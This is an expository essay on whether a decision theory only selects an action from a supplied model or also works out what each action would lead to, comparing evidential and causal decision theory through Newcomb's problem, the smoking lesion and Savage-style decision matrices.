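# Does a decision theory work out what the world would be like, or only choose an action from a model it is given?

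## The question and the calculation behind it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among its available actions, given what it believes and wants. Most decision theorists agree that an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For more than fifty years they have disagreed about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of an outcome given that the agent takes the action, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that the outcome would come about if the agent were to take the action. The two theories usually lead to the same choice, but in some problems they lead to opposite ones.

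Behind that dispute is a less familiar one about whether a decision theory does all the work of reaching a choice or only the last step. Before an agent can apply any rule of choice, it needs beliefs about the world, and it must use them to form some idea of what each action would lead to. A decision theory might cover this earlier work, or it might take the results as given.

An ordinary example shows how the tasks differ. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Schwarz's textbook on rational choice, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She first uses her beliefs, presumably about how hard the exam is and how much she remembers, to work out how likely she is to pass. Schwarz has her arrive at 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. Then she has to choose. If she studies, she has no fun beforehand, and passing has a utility of 1 for her and failing −8.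 If she doesn't study, she has fun, and passing has a utility of 5 and failing −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Choosing the action took only a few multiplications and a comparison. The difficult part was arriving at the 90% and the 20%. A decision theory that is given those two figures only has to do the arithmetic, but one that has to derive them from the student's wider beliefs must also include an account of what it means to suppose that one acts in a certain way, and such accounts differ.

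Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe the same steps as a procedure in *Functional Decision Theory*. The agent has a world model, which includes at least a probability distribution. For each available action, she modifies the model to represent how the world would look if she took that action. Yudkowsky and Soares call the result her "hypothetical" for the action. She calculates an expected utility from each hypothetical and takes the action with the highest. They compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper because the agent doesn't believe them. She only constructs them from her beliefs and discards them after use.

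There are three tasks. The first is forming beliefs, which produces the world model. The second is working out what each action would lead to, which turns the model into hypotheticals. The third is choosing an action. Hardly anyone denies that a decision theory covers the third task. The question here is whether it also covers the second or is given the results.

### Expected utility and two ways of supposing

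A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain is 90% confident of rain. Write *U(o)* for the utility of an outcome *o*. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \text{ if } a)\; U(o)$$

where the sum runs over all the outcomes the action might have. The trouble is in the word "if". Probability theory has a ready-made way to read it, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, causal decision theorists reject that reading.

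The ready-made reading is conditioning: updating a probability distribution as if one had learned that the agent took the action. In practice one discards every possibility in which she does something else and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1. The conditional probability of *o* given *a*, written P(*o* | *a*), is the probability of both together divided by the probability of *a*. EDT puts this into the formula:

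$$EU_{EDT}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\; U(o)$$

An action that the agent is certain she won't take has no conditional expected utility, because calculating it would require dividing by the action's probability, which is zero. Yudkowsky and Soares leave such actions out of the comparison. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, instead require a model in which every action has a nonzero probability.

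CDT interprets "if" as an intervention, and calculating an intervention's effects requires a causal graph as well as a probability distribution. A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows run from causes to their direct effects. For example, low air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to the reading and another from pressure to storms. Someone who sees a low reading should expect a storm, unless the reading is low only because they pushed the needle down with a finger. Pushing the needle is an intervention because it sets a variable from outside, which cuts the arrows coming into that variable and leaves the arrows going out of it.

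The mathematics follows the picture closely. In a causal graph every variable has a probability distribution that depends only on its direct causes, and multiplying these distributions together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. To intervene on a variable one deletes its own factor from the product, since its usual causes no longer matter, and inserts the chosen value wherever the variable appears as a cause of something else. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this operation as *do*, and with it CDT becomes

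$$EU_{CDT}(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid do(a))\; U(o)$$

Everitt and colleagues add a condition that matters for everything below: the *do* operation has no definition until somebody has specified a causal graph.

They also give the clearest statement of how the two formulas differ. Suppose the world has some hidden state *s* that the agent can't see and that her action doesn't cause, although it may influence both her action and the outcome. Then

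$$P(o \mid a) = \sum_{s} P(o \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a)$$

$$P(o \mid do(a)) = \sum_{s} P(o \mid s, a)\, P(s)$$

EDT and CDT differ only in the last factor. An EDT agent treats her own action as evidence about the hidden state, and a CDT agent doesn't.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example that shows why one might want the second formula. An agent can pick up a one-dollar bill or a hundred-dollar bill, but not both. Given that she picks up the one-dollar bill, she probably has a good reason, perhaps that someone nearby is paying a thousand dollars for each one-dollar bill. But if, as things stand, she were to pick it up instead of the hundred, she would end up with $99 less.

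CDT is older than this notation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed in a 1972 letter to David Lewis that the agent should use the probability of a conditional such as "if I were to take one box, the box would be full". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978. Brian Skyrms then avoided such conditionals by sorting the facts into those the agent can influence and those she can't, and weighting the second kind by her plain credences, as in the formula with P(*s*). Meek and Glymour brought causal graphs into the dispute in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), and Hitchcock extended their analysis in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016). These versions give different results in some special cases, but not in the two below.

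For most decisions, the choice between EDT and CDT makes no difference. Conditioning and intervening give the same numbers if the action causes everything that correlates with it. This is true for the student if studying correlates with passing only because it helps. The theories can disagree when something correlates with the action for another reason.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of this kind in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if the forecast was that she would one-box. She knows all of this. Each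 dollar counts as one unit of utility.

An EDT agent conditions. Given that she takes one box, the probability that it is full is 0.99, so one-boxing has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given that she takes both, the opaque box is full with probability 0.01, and two-boxing comes to 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 999,000 for the first figure, which must be a slip, since they get 990,000 from the same probabilities a page or two later.)

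A CDT agent first draws the graph. Her predisposition influences both her choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines what is in the opaque box. Her choice has an arrow to her winnings but none to the box. Intervening on her choice cuts its link to her predisposition, so the probability *p* that the box is full does not change. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000 × *p*. Two-boxing is worth 1,001,000 × *p* + 1,000 × (1 − *p*), which simplifies to 1,000,000 × *p* + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth 1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she takes both boxes.

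The conflict doesn't require 99% accuracy. With these payoffs, one-boxing has the higher conditional expected utility whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues point out that a predictor need not be much better than random if the stakes are high enough, so they think problems with this structure are fairly common. Their examples include employers who try to predict whether an employee is trustworthy.

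One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers reply, in Schwarz's comparison, that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. They also imagine a friend who has looked inside the opaque box. She would advise taking both boxes whether it is empty or full. The agent knows this without hearing from her, so two-boxers conclude that the agent should take both. The dispute remains unsettled. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers, with 931 responses, in which 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

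The EDT agent and the CDT agent disagree about one input, the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent takes it alone. The EDT agent enters 0.99 and the CDT agent enters *p*. They can still agree on every fact in the story, including the predictor's record and when the box was filled or left empty. They can also agree that more money is better and that one should pick the option with the larger number.

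### The smoking lesion

The smoking lesion is a problem of much the same shape in which most people's sympathies lie with CDT. It takes place in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion does, and the lesion also makes people love smoking, so smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. An agent who can't tell whether she has the lesion is deciding whether to smoke. (Everitt and colleagues find the story confusing, given what everybody knows about real cigarettes, and tell it about a parasite that makes its hosts want to pet kittens.)

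In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer, as do 1% of people without it. Smoking has a utility of 1,000 and avoiding cancer 1,000,000. A full calculation also requires the share of the population with the lesion and the smoking rates among people with and without it. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population has the lesion, and that 90% of people with it smoke, compared with 10% of people without it.

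An EDT agent first calculates how likely the lesion is given each choice. Out of every 100 people, 45 smoke and have the lesion, and 5 smoke and do not. A smoker therefore has the lesion with probability 45/50 = 0.9, and by the same reasoning a non-smoker has it with probability 0.1. The probability of escaping cancer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108 given smoking, and 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.892 given refraining. Smoking has an expected utility of 1,000 + 0.108 × 1,000,000 = 109,000, and refraining has one of 892,000, so the agent refrains.

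For CDT, the graph has an arrow from the lesion to smoking and another from the lesion to cancer. Intervening on smoking cuts the first arrow, so the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5 whichever action the agent considers. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 for both actions. Smoking has an expected utility of 501,000 and refraining has 500,000, so she smokes. The difference of 1,000 is the utility she gets from smoking itself.

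As Schwarz puts the complaint against EDT, if you care about whether you have cancer, and not whether you know it, there is no point in making your life worse to suppress the evidence. That seems right about the case as described, but defenders of EDT answer that the case is unrealistic. They argue that the lesion can only make people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke, and a person can notice her own desires. Once she notices whether she has the craving, her behaviour can give her no further evidence about the lesion. Given what she then knows, cancer is equally likely whether she smokes or not, so EDT also puts smoking ahead by 1,000. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the "tickle" of desire that she notices.

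Whether or not the defence succeeds, it leaves the EDT formula unchanged. It adds a piece of information to the agent's world model, and this reverses her choice.

### The same probabilities with one arrow reversed

A similar flip is possible for CDT, without touching a single probability. Keep the population exactly as it was and change the causal story. In the new world nobody is born with the lesion. Smoking causes the lesion, and the lesion causes cancer. Half the population smokes; 90% of smokers develop the lesion and so do 10% of non-smokers; the cancer rates with and without the lesion are the same as before. Multiplying out the probabilities gives this distribution, whichever of the two stories one starts from:

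| Lesion | Smokes | With cancer | Without cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4455 | 0.0045 |
| Yes | No | 0.0495 | 0.0005 |
| No | Yes | 0.0005 | 0.0495 |
| No | No | 0.0045 | 0.4455 |

EDT uses only this table and the utilities, so its results can't change. Schwarz likewise notes that, in his version of the example, EDT implies it should make no difference to the agent whether smoking causes cancer or merely indicates a disposition to get it.

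CDT's calculation changes because smoking now has no incoming arrow to cut and the lesion lies downstream of it. The probability of the lesion becomes 0.9 if the agent intervenes to smoke and 0.1 if she intervenes to refrain. The EDT agent was already using these probabilities, so both theories now give the same totals.

| Causal story | EDT: smoke | EDT: refrain | CDT: smoke | CDT: refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
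| The lesion causes smoking | 109,000 | 892,000 | 501,000 | 500,000 |
| Smoking causes the lesion | 109,000 | 892,000 | 109,000 | 892,000 |

An agent who has only the probabilities can't tell which row she is in. Surveying ten million people wouldn't help, because it would only bring her closer to the eight numbers in the distribution above, and both stories fit those numbers perfectly. In both worlds, smokers and non-smokers who have the lesion get cancer equally often, and so do smokers and non-smokers who don't have it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the general point with a diagram in which two-headed arrows join the agent's action to the state of the world. She knows that the two are correlated, but she can't immediately tell from this which way the influence runs.

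An experiment that assigned people to smoke or refrain by the toss of a coin would settle the matter. If the lesion causes smoking, 50% of each group will get cancer. If smoking causes the lesion, 89.2% of the smokers and 10.8% of the non-smokers will. According to MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, an EDT agent can estimate everything she needs by watching similar agents face the same decision, but a CDT agent needs to know what happens under intervention, which in principle means a randomised trial. They add that in cases like Newcomb's problem, the experimenter must assign the actions from outside the system, so that the predictor can't foresee the assignment and adjust the boxes to it.

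Everitt and colleagues have a result that applies far more widely than the three-variable example of the reversed arrow. Any model in which a hidden state influences both action and outcome can be converted into a second model that has only one possible hidden state and keeps every probability involving actions and observations the same. The conversion moves all the uncertainty into chance events that come after the action. An EDT agent behaves identically in both models. A CDT agent behaves like an EDT agent in the second model, because an action can't be evidence about a hidden state that has only one possible value. So if the two theories disagreed in the first model, the CDT agent chooses differently in the second.

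Suppose a modeller of Newcomb's problem leaves the contents of the opaque box out of the hidden state and describes the payoff as a lottery run after the agent chooses. One-boxers get a 99% chance of a million, and two-boxers get a thousand plus a 1% chance of a million. With that model, a CDT agent takes one box, because the expected payoff is 990,000, against 11,000 for taking both. The model is wrong, since the box was full or empty before the agent chose, but nothing in the CDT formula would detect the mistake. Everitt and colleagues say that the modeller must decide which uncertainty goes into the hidden state, and that a general principle for doing so is still an open question.

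An agent doesn't have to commit to a single causal graph. In David Lewis's 1981 version of CDT, she spreads her credence over dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things she cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. She works out the utility of each action under each hypothesis and averages, weighting by her credence. The causal graph becomes one more thing to have beliefs about, which is the first of the three tasks, but it matters just as much as before. Suppose the smoker gives credence *r* to smoking causing the lesion, and the rest to the lesion causing smoking. Smoking gains her 1,000 in the second case and loses her 783,000 in the first, so she should smoke only if *r* is below 1 in 784. The recommendation therefore reverses once her doubt about the direction of one arrow exceeds about an eighth of one percent.

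CDT's answer therefore depends on the graph it is given as well as on the probabilities. CDT still has content of its own, because two people can agree that the lesion causes smoking and still disagree about whether to smoke, and CDT implies that one of them is right. But anyone who says that CDT "gets the smoking lesion right" is crediting both its formula and the graph.

EDT also depends on its inputs, though less obviously. It needs no graph, but it does need a probability distribution that fits this particular agent, with her cravings and whatever else she knows about herself. The tickle defence shows how much this fit can matter. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective but seldom distinguish the agent's model from the reality it is meant to describe. He represents the agent's model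 as a variable, separate from the equations that govern the world, and defines EDT and CDT as two ways of getting from that variable to an action. On these definitions, both theories work from a supplied model, meaning a world model that the theory neither builds nor corrects.

Not everyone would accept that definition. There are five main positions on what a decision theory includes and what it has to be given.

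- A decision theory only selects an action. It takes over the available actions, their possible outcomes and the relevant probabilities, usually in a decision matrix (a table of actions against states of the world), and everything needed to fill in the table is somebody else's business.
- Causal and evidential theorists share a rule and differ over the model. This is the view of Meek and Glymour, who argue, in the summary that Stern (2019) gives in *Decision and Intervention*, that an agent who maximises conditional expected utility will follow CDT's advice if she represents herself as intervening and EDT's advice if she doesn't.
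- A decision theory includes the method for working out what each action would lead to, so that EDT, CDT and newer rivals such as functional decision theory (FDT), which ranks the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure, are competing ways of building hypotheticals from a world model.
- A decision theory must find how outcomes depend on the choice. On this view a theory that waits for the right graph has skipped the hard part, and Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, count it among CDT's weaknesses that it needs a graph in which the agent's action is a single node.
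- Learning a model and choosing cannot be separated, because the agent is part of the world it models, and what it learns depends partly on how it chooses.

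## The view that a decision theory only selects an action

On the narrowest view, the agent starts with a finished table of what her actions might lead to, and decision theory only selects one of those actions. People who hold this view can cite the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, which is still the usual way to set out a decision problem.

In Savage's framework, states are ways the world might be that matter to the decision but lie outside the agent's control, and consequences are the things she cares about. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. If *a*(*s*) is the consequence of performing act *a* in state *s*, the expected utility of the act is

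$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\; U(a(s))$$

Only states have probabilities here, so the agent has no credence about which act she will perform. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) likewise stipulate that a state of the world does not specify any choices. In their home insurance example, whether the owner paid the premium is part of the outcome. A storm hitting the house would be part of the state.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma says the standard way to display such a problem since Savage has been a matrix, with acts as rows and states as columns. Her example is someone wondering whether to live on a boat.

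| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy |
|---|---|---|
| Move aboard | A floating home that comes through storms intact | A floating home that storms damage |
| Stay ashore | No change | No change |

Suppose staying ashore has a utility of 0, living on a seaworthy boat has a utility of 10, and living on an unseaworthy one has a utility of −20. If *p* is her credence that the boat is seaworthy, living on it has an expected utility of 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 30*p* − 20, so she should move if *p* is above two thirds. The decision theory takes *p* as given, and she would need a marine surveyor to help her judge whether it should be 0.6 or 0.8.

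The formula no longer contains the troublesome "if" from P(*o* if *a*). The function *a*(*s*) now specifies what an act would lead to, and the agent has this function before she starts calculating.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, from the 1940s, covers even less. It starts from lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and constrains how an agent may rank them. As *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* points out, the theory does not specify how an act generates a lottery.

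Decision theories that only select an action can still differ. Suppose someone whose utility is proportional to money must choose between £10 for certain and a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Both options have an expected utility of 10, so expected utility theory ranks them equally. The philosopher Lara Buchak's rule instead starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting it. If that function squares the probability, the coin flip is worth 0 + 0.5² × 20 = 5, and the person should take the £10. Followers of the two rules can agree about the coin, the payoffs and the value of each pound. They disagree only about choosing, the third of the three tasks, so a theory confined to that task would still have content.

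### One rule for every model

The main argument for keeping the model outside the theory is modularity. Learning a model from data is a separate job from making a decision given a model, and a rule for making decisions should work on any model, whatever its variables stand for. If drinking causes a fall and the fall causes a death, the rule should treat the graph exactly as it would treat *a* → *b* → *c*. A rule that depended on what the variables meant would need to contain facts about alcohol, and further facts for every new subject.

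A story about a professor of decision analysis illustrates the same point. He taught petroleum engineers and learned not to use examples about petroleum. If he asked the class to suppose that a well had a 40% chance of striking oil, somebody would ask what kind of rock it was. An oil company should ask that, because the answer helps determine whether 40% is the right figure, but he was trying to teach them what to do given the 40%. If drilling costs 30 and oil is worth 100, the expected gain is 0.4 × 100 − 30 = 10, whatever the rock. His main example became choosing where to hold a party when the weather is uncertain.

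Some probabilistic programming languages separate the model from the algorithm that chooses a decision. A user can write down almost any model, and one general-purpose algorithm then finds the best decision in it. In cognitive science, *Unifying the Mind* (Danks 2014) describes two decision algorithms that take a causal graph as input.

In a related argument, an agent has a complete mathematical model of the world, which gives the outcomes that every possible state would produce. She would understand all of physics but would not yet have a decision theory. The model would describe the world in which she drinks poison as thoroughly as the one in which she pours it away, but it would not rank them.

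The same division appears in everyday cases. An agent sees that her shoelaces are undone, and she knows from experience that certain finger movements would tie them. On the narrow view, both are ordinary knowledge, and decision theory applies only when she considers whether to bend down.

These are good reasons to separate forming beliefs from choosing. They are weaker reasons to count the step between the two, working out what each action would lead to, as part of forming beliefs. In the modularity argument, the rule receives a graph, which does not include an expected utility for each action. The expected utilities still have to be calculated, whether by intervening, as in CDT, or by conditioning, as in EDT. Either operation works just as well on *a* → *b* → *c* as on drinking, falling and death, so a rule with one of them built in would still be modular.

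The argument about physics has a similar gap. A model of every possible state includes far more worlds than the agent can use, including some in which she acts differently and the moon is also missing. She needs some way to select the worlds worth comparing. Both sides of the argument have decision theory do more than choose an action. Those who make the argument use it to select the worlds, and their opponents go further and count any method of varying the elements of a model as a decision theory.

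For the narrow view to hold, then, the theory has to receive a completed matrix, with the columns chosen and their probabilities filled in.

### The student's delight

The student from the previous section shows how much depends on the columns. In Schwarz's *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the textbook she comes from, she begins by drawing this matrix (the utilities are in the cells):

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
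|---|---|---|
| Study | Pass, no fun (1) | Fail, no fun (−8) |
| Don't study | Pass, fun (5) | Fail, fun (−2) |

She is delighted, because not studying is better in both columns. Decision theorists say that not studying *dominates* studying. If *p* is her credence that she will pass, studying has an expected utility of 9*p* − 8 and not studying has one of 7*p* − 2. The difference in favor of not studying is 6 − 2*p*, which is at least 4 whatever *p* is.

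The arithmetic is correct, but the advice is bad. Whether she passes depends partly on whether she studies, so no single value of *p* is correct for both rows. This kind of matrix is usable only if its states are independent of the acts. Thoma's boat example could have the same problem. If the buyer would repair the hull before moving in, she has some control over whether the boat is seaworthy.

One way to repair the student's matrix is to define its states by how her result depends on studying. She has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. These figures determine the probabilities of three new states, assuming that studying never makes anybody fail and that her choice is no evidence about which state she is in.

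| | Passes either way (0.2) | Passes only if she studies (0.7) | Fails either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 | −2 |

The total for studying is 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the total for not studying is 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6. These are the same totals as in the previous section, and Savage's formula gives them without using any "if".

But the "if" has only moved into the heading of the middle column. "Passes only if she studies" is a statement about what each of her actions would lead to, and she can't assign it a probability of 0.7 until she has worked that out. The coin flip also needs an "if" in a column heading. Schwarz specifies that nobody flips the coin if the agent takes the £10, so "the coin lands heads" can't be true in the row where she takes the money. The heading would have to be something like "the coin would land heads if somebody flipped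 it". Schwarz remarks that it is hard to find suitable states in cases like this.

### Independent in which sense?

"Independent" could mean several things. A state is logically independent of an act if every combination of the two is possible. This condition is too weak, because the student's first matrix meets it, since some people study and fail and others pass without studying. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that the agent performs it would leave the state's probability unchanged, so that P(*s* | *a*) = P(*s*). A state is causally independent of an act if the act has no causal influence on whether the state obtains.

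Schwarz shows that the choice between the last two is the choice between EDT and CDT. If the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, P(*s* | *a*) can replace P(*s*) in Savage's formula without changing the sum:

$$\sum_{s} P(s)\, U(a(s)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\, U(a(s)) = EU_{EDT}(a)$$

If the states are causally independent of the acts, intervening on the act leaves their probabilities alone, and the replacement is P(*s* | *do*(*a*)):

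$$\sum_{s} P(s)\, U(a(s)) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid do(a))\, U(a(s)) = EU_{CDT}(a)$$

The left-hand side is the same in both lines. Both theorists apply Savage's formula, and they differ over which columns they allow.

For the student as described, this makes no difference, since her three repaired states pass both tests. But suppose studying is useless for this exam, and some aptitude she can't detect in herself both inclines people to study and makes them pass. As before, 90% of those who study pass, and 20% of those who don't. Her original matrix still fails the probabilistic test, because passing is more likely given that she studies. An EDT agent uses the 90% and the 20%, gets 0.1 and −0.6 again, and studies. The original matrix now passes the causal test, however, because studying has no influence on the result. One value of *p* is right for both rows, and a CDT agent doesn't study. Schwarz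 remarks that each camp accuses the other of making much the same mistake as the student.

Newcomb's problem divides in the same way. Here are two pairs of columns for it, with the winnings in dollars:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

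With "full" and "empty" as the states, taking both boxes dominates. CDT allows these states because the choice does not affect what is in the box, while EDT rejects them because the choice is strong evidence about the contents.

With "right" and "wrong" as the states, neither row dominates. If the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of people, the forecast is right with probability 0.99 whichever choice the agent makes, so EDT allows these columns. They give the same totals that EDT reached in the previous section, which favor taking one box. CDT rejects these columns because the forecast already exists and the agent's choice makes it right or wrong. Every cell in the table is correct, and both halves describe the same boxes, predictor and payoffs, but they lead to opposite choices.

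An EDT agent doesn't have to find independent columns. In a method Schwarz describes, the agent can use any columns she likes, as long as each act together with each state settles everything she cares about. She lets the columns' probabilities vary from row to row by using P(*s* | *a*) in place of P(*s*). She can even use the outcomes themselves as the columns, which deals with the coin that nobody flips. This method is often easier, but it takes her outside Savage's framework, where acts have no probabilities, so she can't condition on them. It also makes conditioning part of the rule, a task that the narrow view assigns to the model.

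### "That is the modeller's job"

A defender of the narrow view can reply that choosing the matrix is the modeller's job, just as assessing the rock is the geologist's. On this view, the student's bad answer came from a bad table, not from the formula. Hammond (2025) observes that normative models usually assume an agent who maximises expected utility within "a complete and correctly specified decision model". If the specification is wrong, maximising expected utility within the model does not guarantee a good choice.

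This is convincing about the student's original mistake, since CDT and EDT theorists would both correct her table and agree on the totals. It is also convincing about careless uses of statistics. *Random variables and Evidential Decision Theory* points out that a graph with an arrow from smoking to cancer is implicitly a generalisation about many people, each with their own smoking and their own cancer. A decision requires a probability for one person's particular choice. Somebody who applies a decision rule directly to population figures and dislikes the result may only have skipped a step in the modelling.

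Taken to its conclusion, the reply implies that Newcomb's problem isn't a problem in decision theory, and that the difficulty lies in translating an underspecified story into a payoff table. Suppose the agent is a computer program and the predictor can test-run her code beforehand. Then the question is which program to submit, and one that takes a single box earns a million while one that takes both earns a thousand. If instead a bug makes the forecast depend on some unrelated person's choice, she should take both boxes. CDT and EDT agree once the translator has settled on one of these stories.

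This is much harder to say about the version with a 99% accurate predictor. The two sides can agree on every fact in that story, so inspecting the boxes further would not show whether the columns should be "full" and "empty" or "right" and "wrong". A modeller who uses the first pair has already decided in favour of two-boxing, and one who uses the second has decided in favour of one-boxing, so the decision theory is left only to multiply probabilities by utilities and compare the totals.

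So the reply protects the selection rule by moving the contested step into its input. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* calls the rule for that step a "supposition rule". It specifies what the agent supposes to be different, what she holds fixed and what she allows to vary along with it. Two theories can share the full causal and statistical model, including every physical effect of every act, and still attach different probabilities to the outcomes of the same act because they use different supposition rules. A modeller who fills in the matrix is applying some such rule, even if she doesn't realise it.

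Requiring an accurate causal graph still leaves a choice of which graph to use. *Decision theory*, an essay on how an agent might calculate what "would" happen if she acted otherwise, adopts Pearl's graphs as a general method but finds three plausible ways to set one up for an agent.

The same ambiguity arises outside Newcomb's problem, in decision markets, where traders bet on how things will turn out under each option and bets on the options not chosen are void. *Decision Selection Bias* gives the example of a company deciding whether to dismiss its chief executive. The board wants to know what share price each decision would cause, but the market gives the price conditional on each decision.

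Suppose the company is equally likely to be healthy or in trouble, and only the board knows which. With the chief executive in place, its shares are worth 100 if it is healthy and 60 if it is in trouble, and dismissing her would add 5 in either case. Traders expect the board to dismiss her 90% of the time if the company is in trouble and 10% of the time if it is healthy. The price conditional on dismissal is then 0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 105 = 69, and the price conditional on keeping her is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 96. A board that picks the option with the higher price keeps her and forgoes the gain of 5. Picking the higher number is a good rule, but it doesn't determine which two numbers the board should compare.

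There are also decisions for which nobody could supply a finished table. Hammond studies what he calls enlivened decision trees, which grow over time in ways that nobody can accurately model in full detail beforehand. He considers this a more severe limitation than a misspecified model or an unforeseen contingency, because theorists usually represent those two problems within a state space large enough to include whatever the agent left out.

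A defender of this view can accept all this and keep the narrow definition. Decision theory would still include Savage's formula, Buchak's rival to it, and the question of how to rank lotteries. Whether to take one box or two would be a modelling question. But the geologist can defend her 40% by drilling wells, and the modeller has no comparable way to defend her choice of columns. She would have to argue that an agent ought, or ought not, to hold the contents of the box fixed when deciding what to do.

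## The view that causal and evidential theorists share a rule and differ over the model

The facts of Newcomb's problem don't settle whether its columns should be "full" and "empty" or "right" and "wrong". Meek and Glymour trace that choice to the model rather than to a theory of rational choice. They argue that much of the debate between causal and evidential theorists is misplaced, because both camps can use the EDT formula and differ only over what to condition on. One can condition on an event, such as smoking, or on a separate event, an action that brings it about. Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, quotes their diagnosis that causal decision theorists and most of their critics differ "about whether an action is an intervention".

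A causal graph can represent the separate event as a variable for intervening, with an arrow to the action and no incoming arrows. This variable has one value for each action the agent might force herself to take, and one more for leaving the action to its usual causes. If she intervenes to smoke, she smokes whatever else is true of her, but if she doesn't intervene, her smoking depends on the lesion as before.

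The argument then relies on a standard assumption about causal graphs, the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or they have a common effect that the agent already knows about. The intervention variable has no causes in the graph and no effect on the lesion. So as long as the agent doesn't yet know whether she will smoke, intervening to smoke gives her no evidence about whether she has the lesion.

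### The smoking lesion with one more variable

Write *L* for the lesion, *I* for the intervention, *S* for smoking and *C* for cancer. When the lesion causes smoking, the enlarged model is

$$P(L, I, S, C) = P(L)\,P(I)\,P(S \mid L, I)\,P(C \mid L)$$

If an agent conditions on "I intervene to smoke", the probability of the lesion stays at 0.5, because *L* and *I* are independent. She therefore gets CDT's figures by ordinary conditioning, without cutting any arrows: 501,000 for intervening to smoke and 500,000 for intervening to refrain. If she is practically certain that she isn't intervening and conditions on "I smoke" instead, the population figures apply, and she gets EDT's 109,000.

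The same can be done for the world in which smoking causes the lesion:

| The agent conditions on | The lesion causes smoking | Smoking causes the lesion |
|---|---|---|
| "I smoke" | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| "I refrain" | 892,000 | 892,000 |
| "I intervene to smoke" | 501,000 | 109,000 |
| "I intervene to refrain" | 500,000 | 892,000 |

In the smaller model, both causal stories gave the same eight probabilities, so the EDT formula gave the same result for both. With the extra variable, the two stories have different probability distributions. Intervening to smoke is no evidence of the lesion in one story but strong evidence of it in the other. Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* defends the general thesis that the probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind.

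The agent still needs the causal information. A survey of people who smoke from habit or craving would include nobody who intervenes, so it can't supply the bottom two rows. She has to get them from a causal graph together with the Markov condition, or from an experiment like the coin toss described earlier.

The method also works when the correlation has a stranger origin. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* describes a man called Muggsy, who lives on a planet where two separate genes make people short. One also disposes them to smoke, and the other to get lung cancer. Muggsy knows he is short but not which genes he has, and he finds smoking unpleasant.

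Suppose that half the population has each gene, independently of the other. People are short exactly if they have at least one of the genes, and they smoke exactly if they have the smoking gene. Short people then divide equally into those with both genes, those with only the smoking gene and those with only the cancer gene. Half of the short smokers have the cancer gene, and so do all the short non-smokers. Learning that he smokes would therefore be good news for Muggsy, but learning that he intervenes to smoke would not, because the probability that he has the cancer gene would stay at two thirds. If he conditions on interventions, he abstains, as a CDT agent would.

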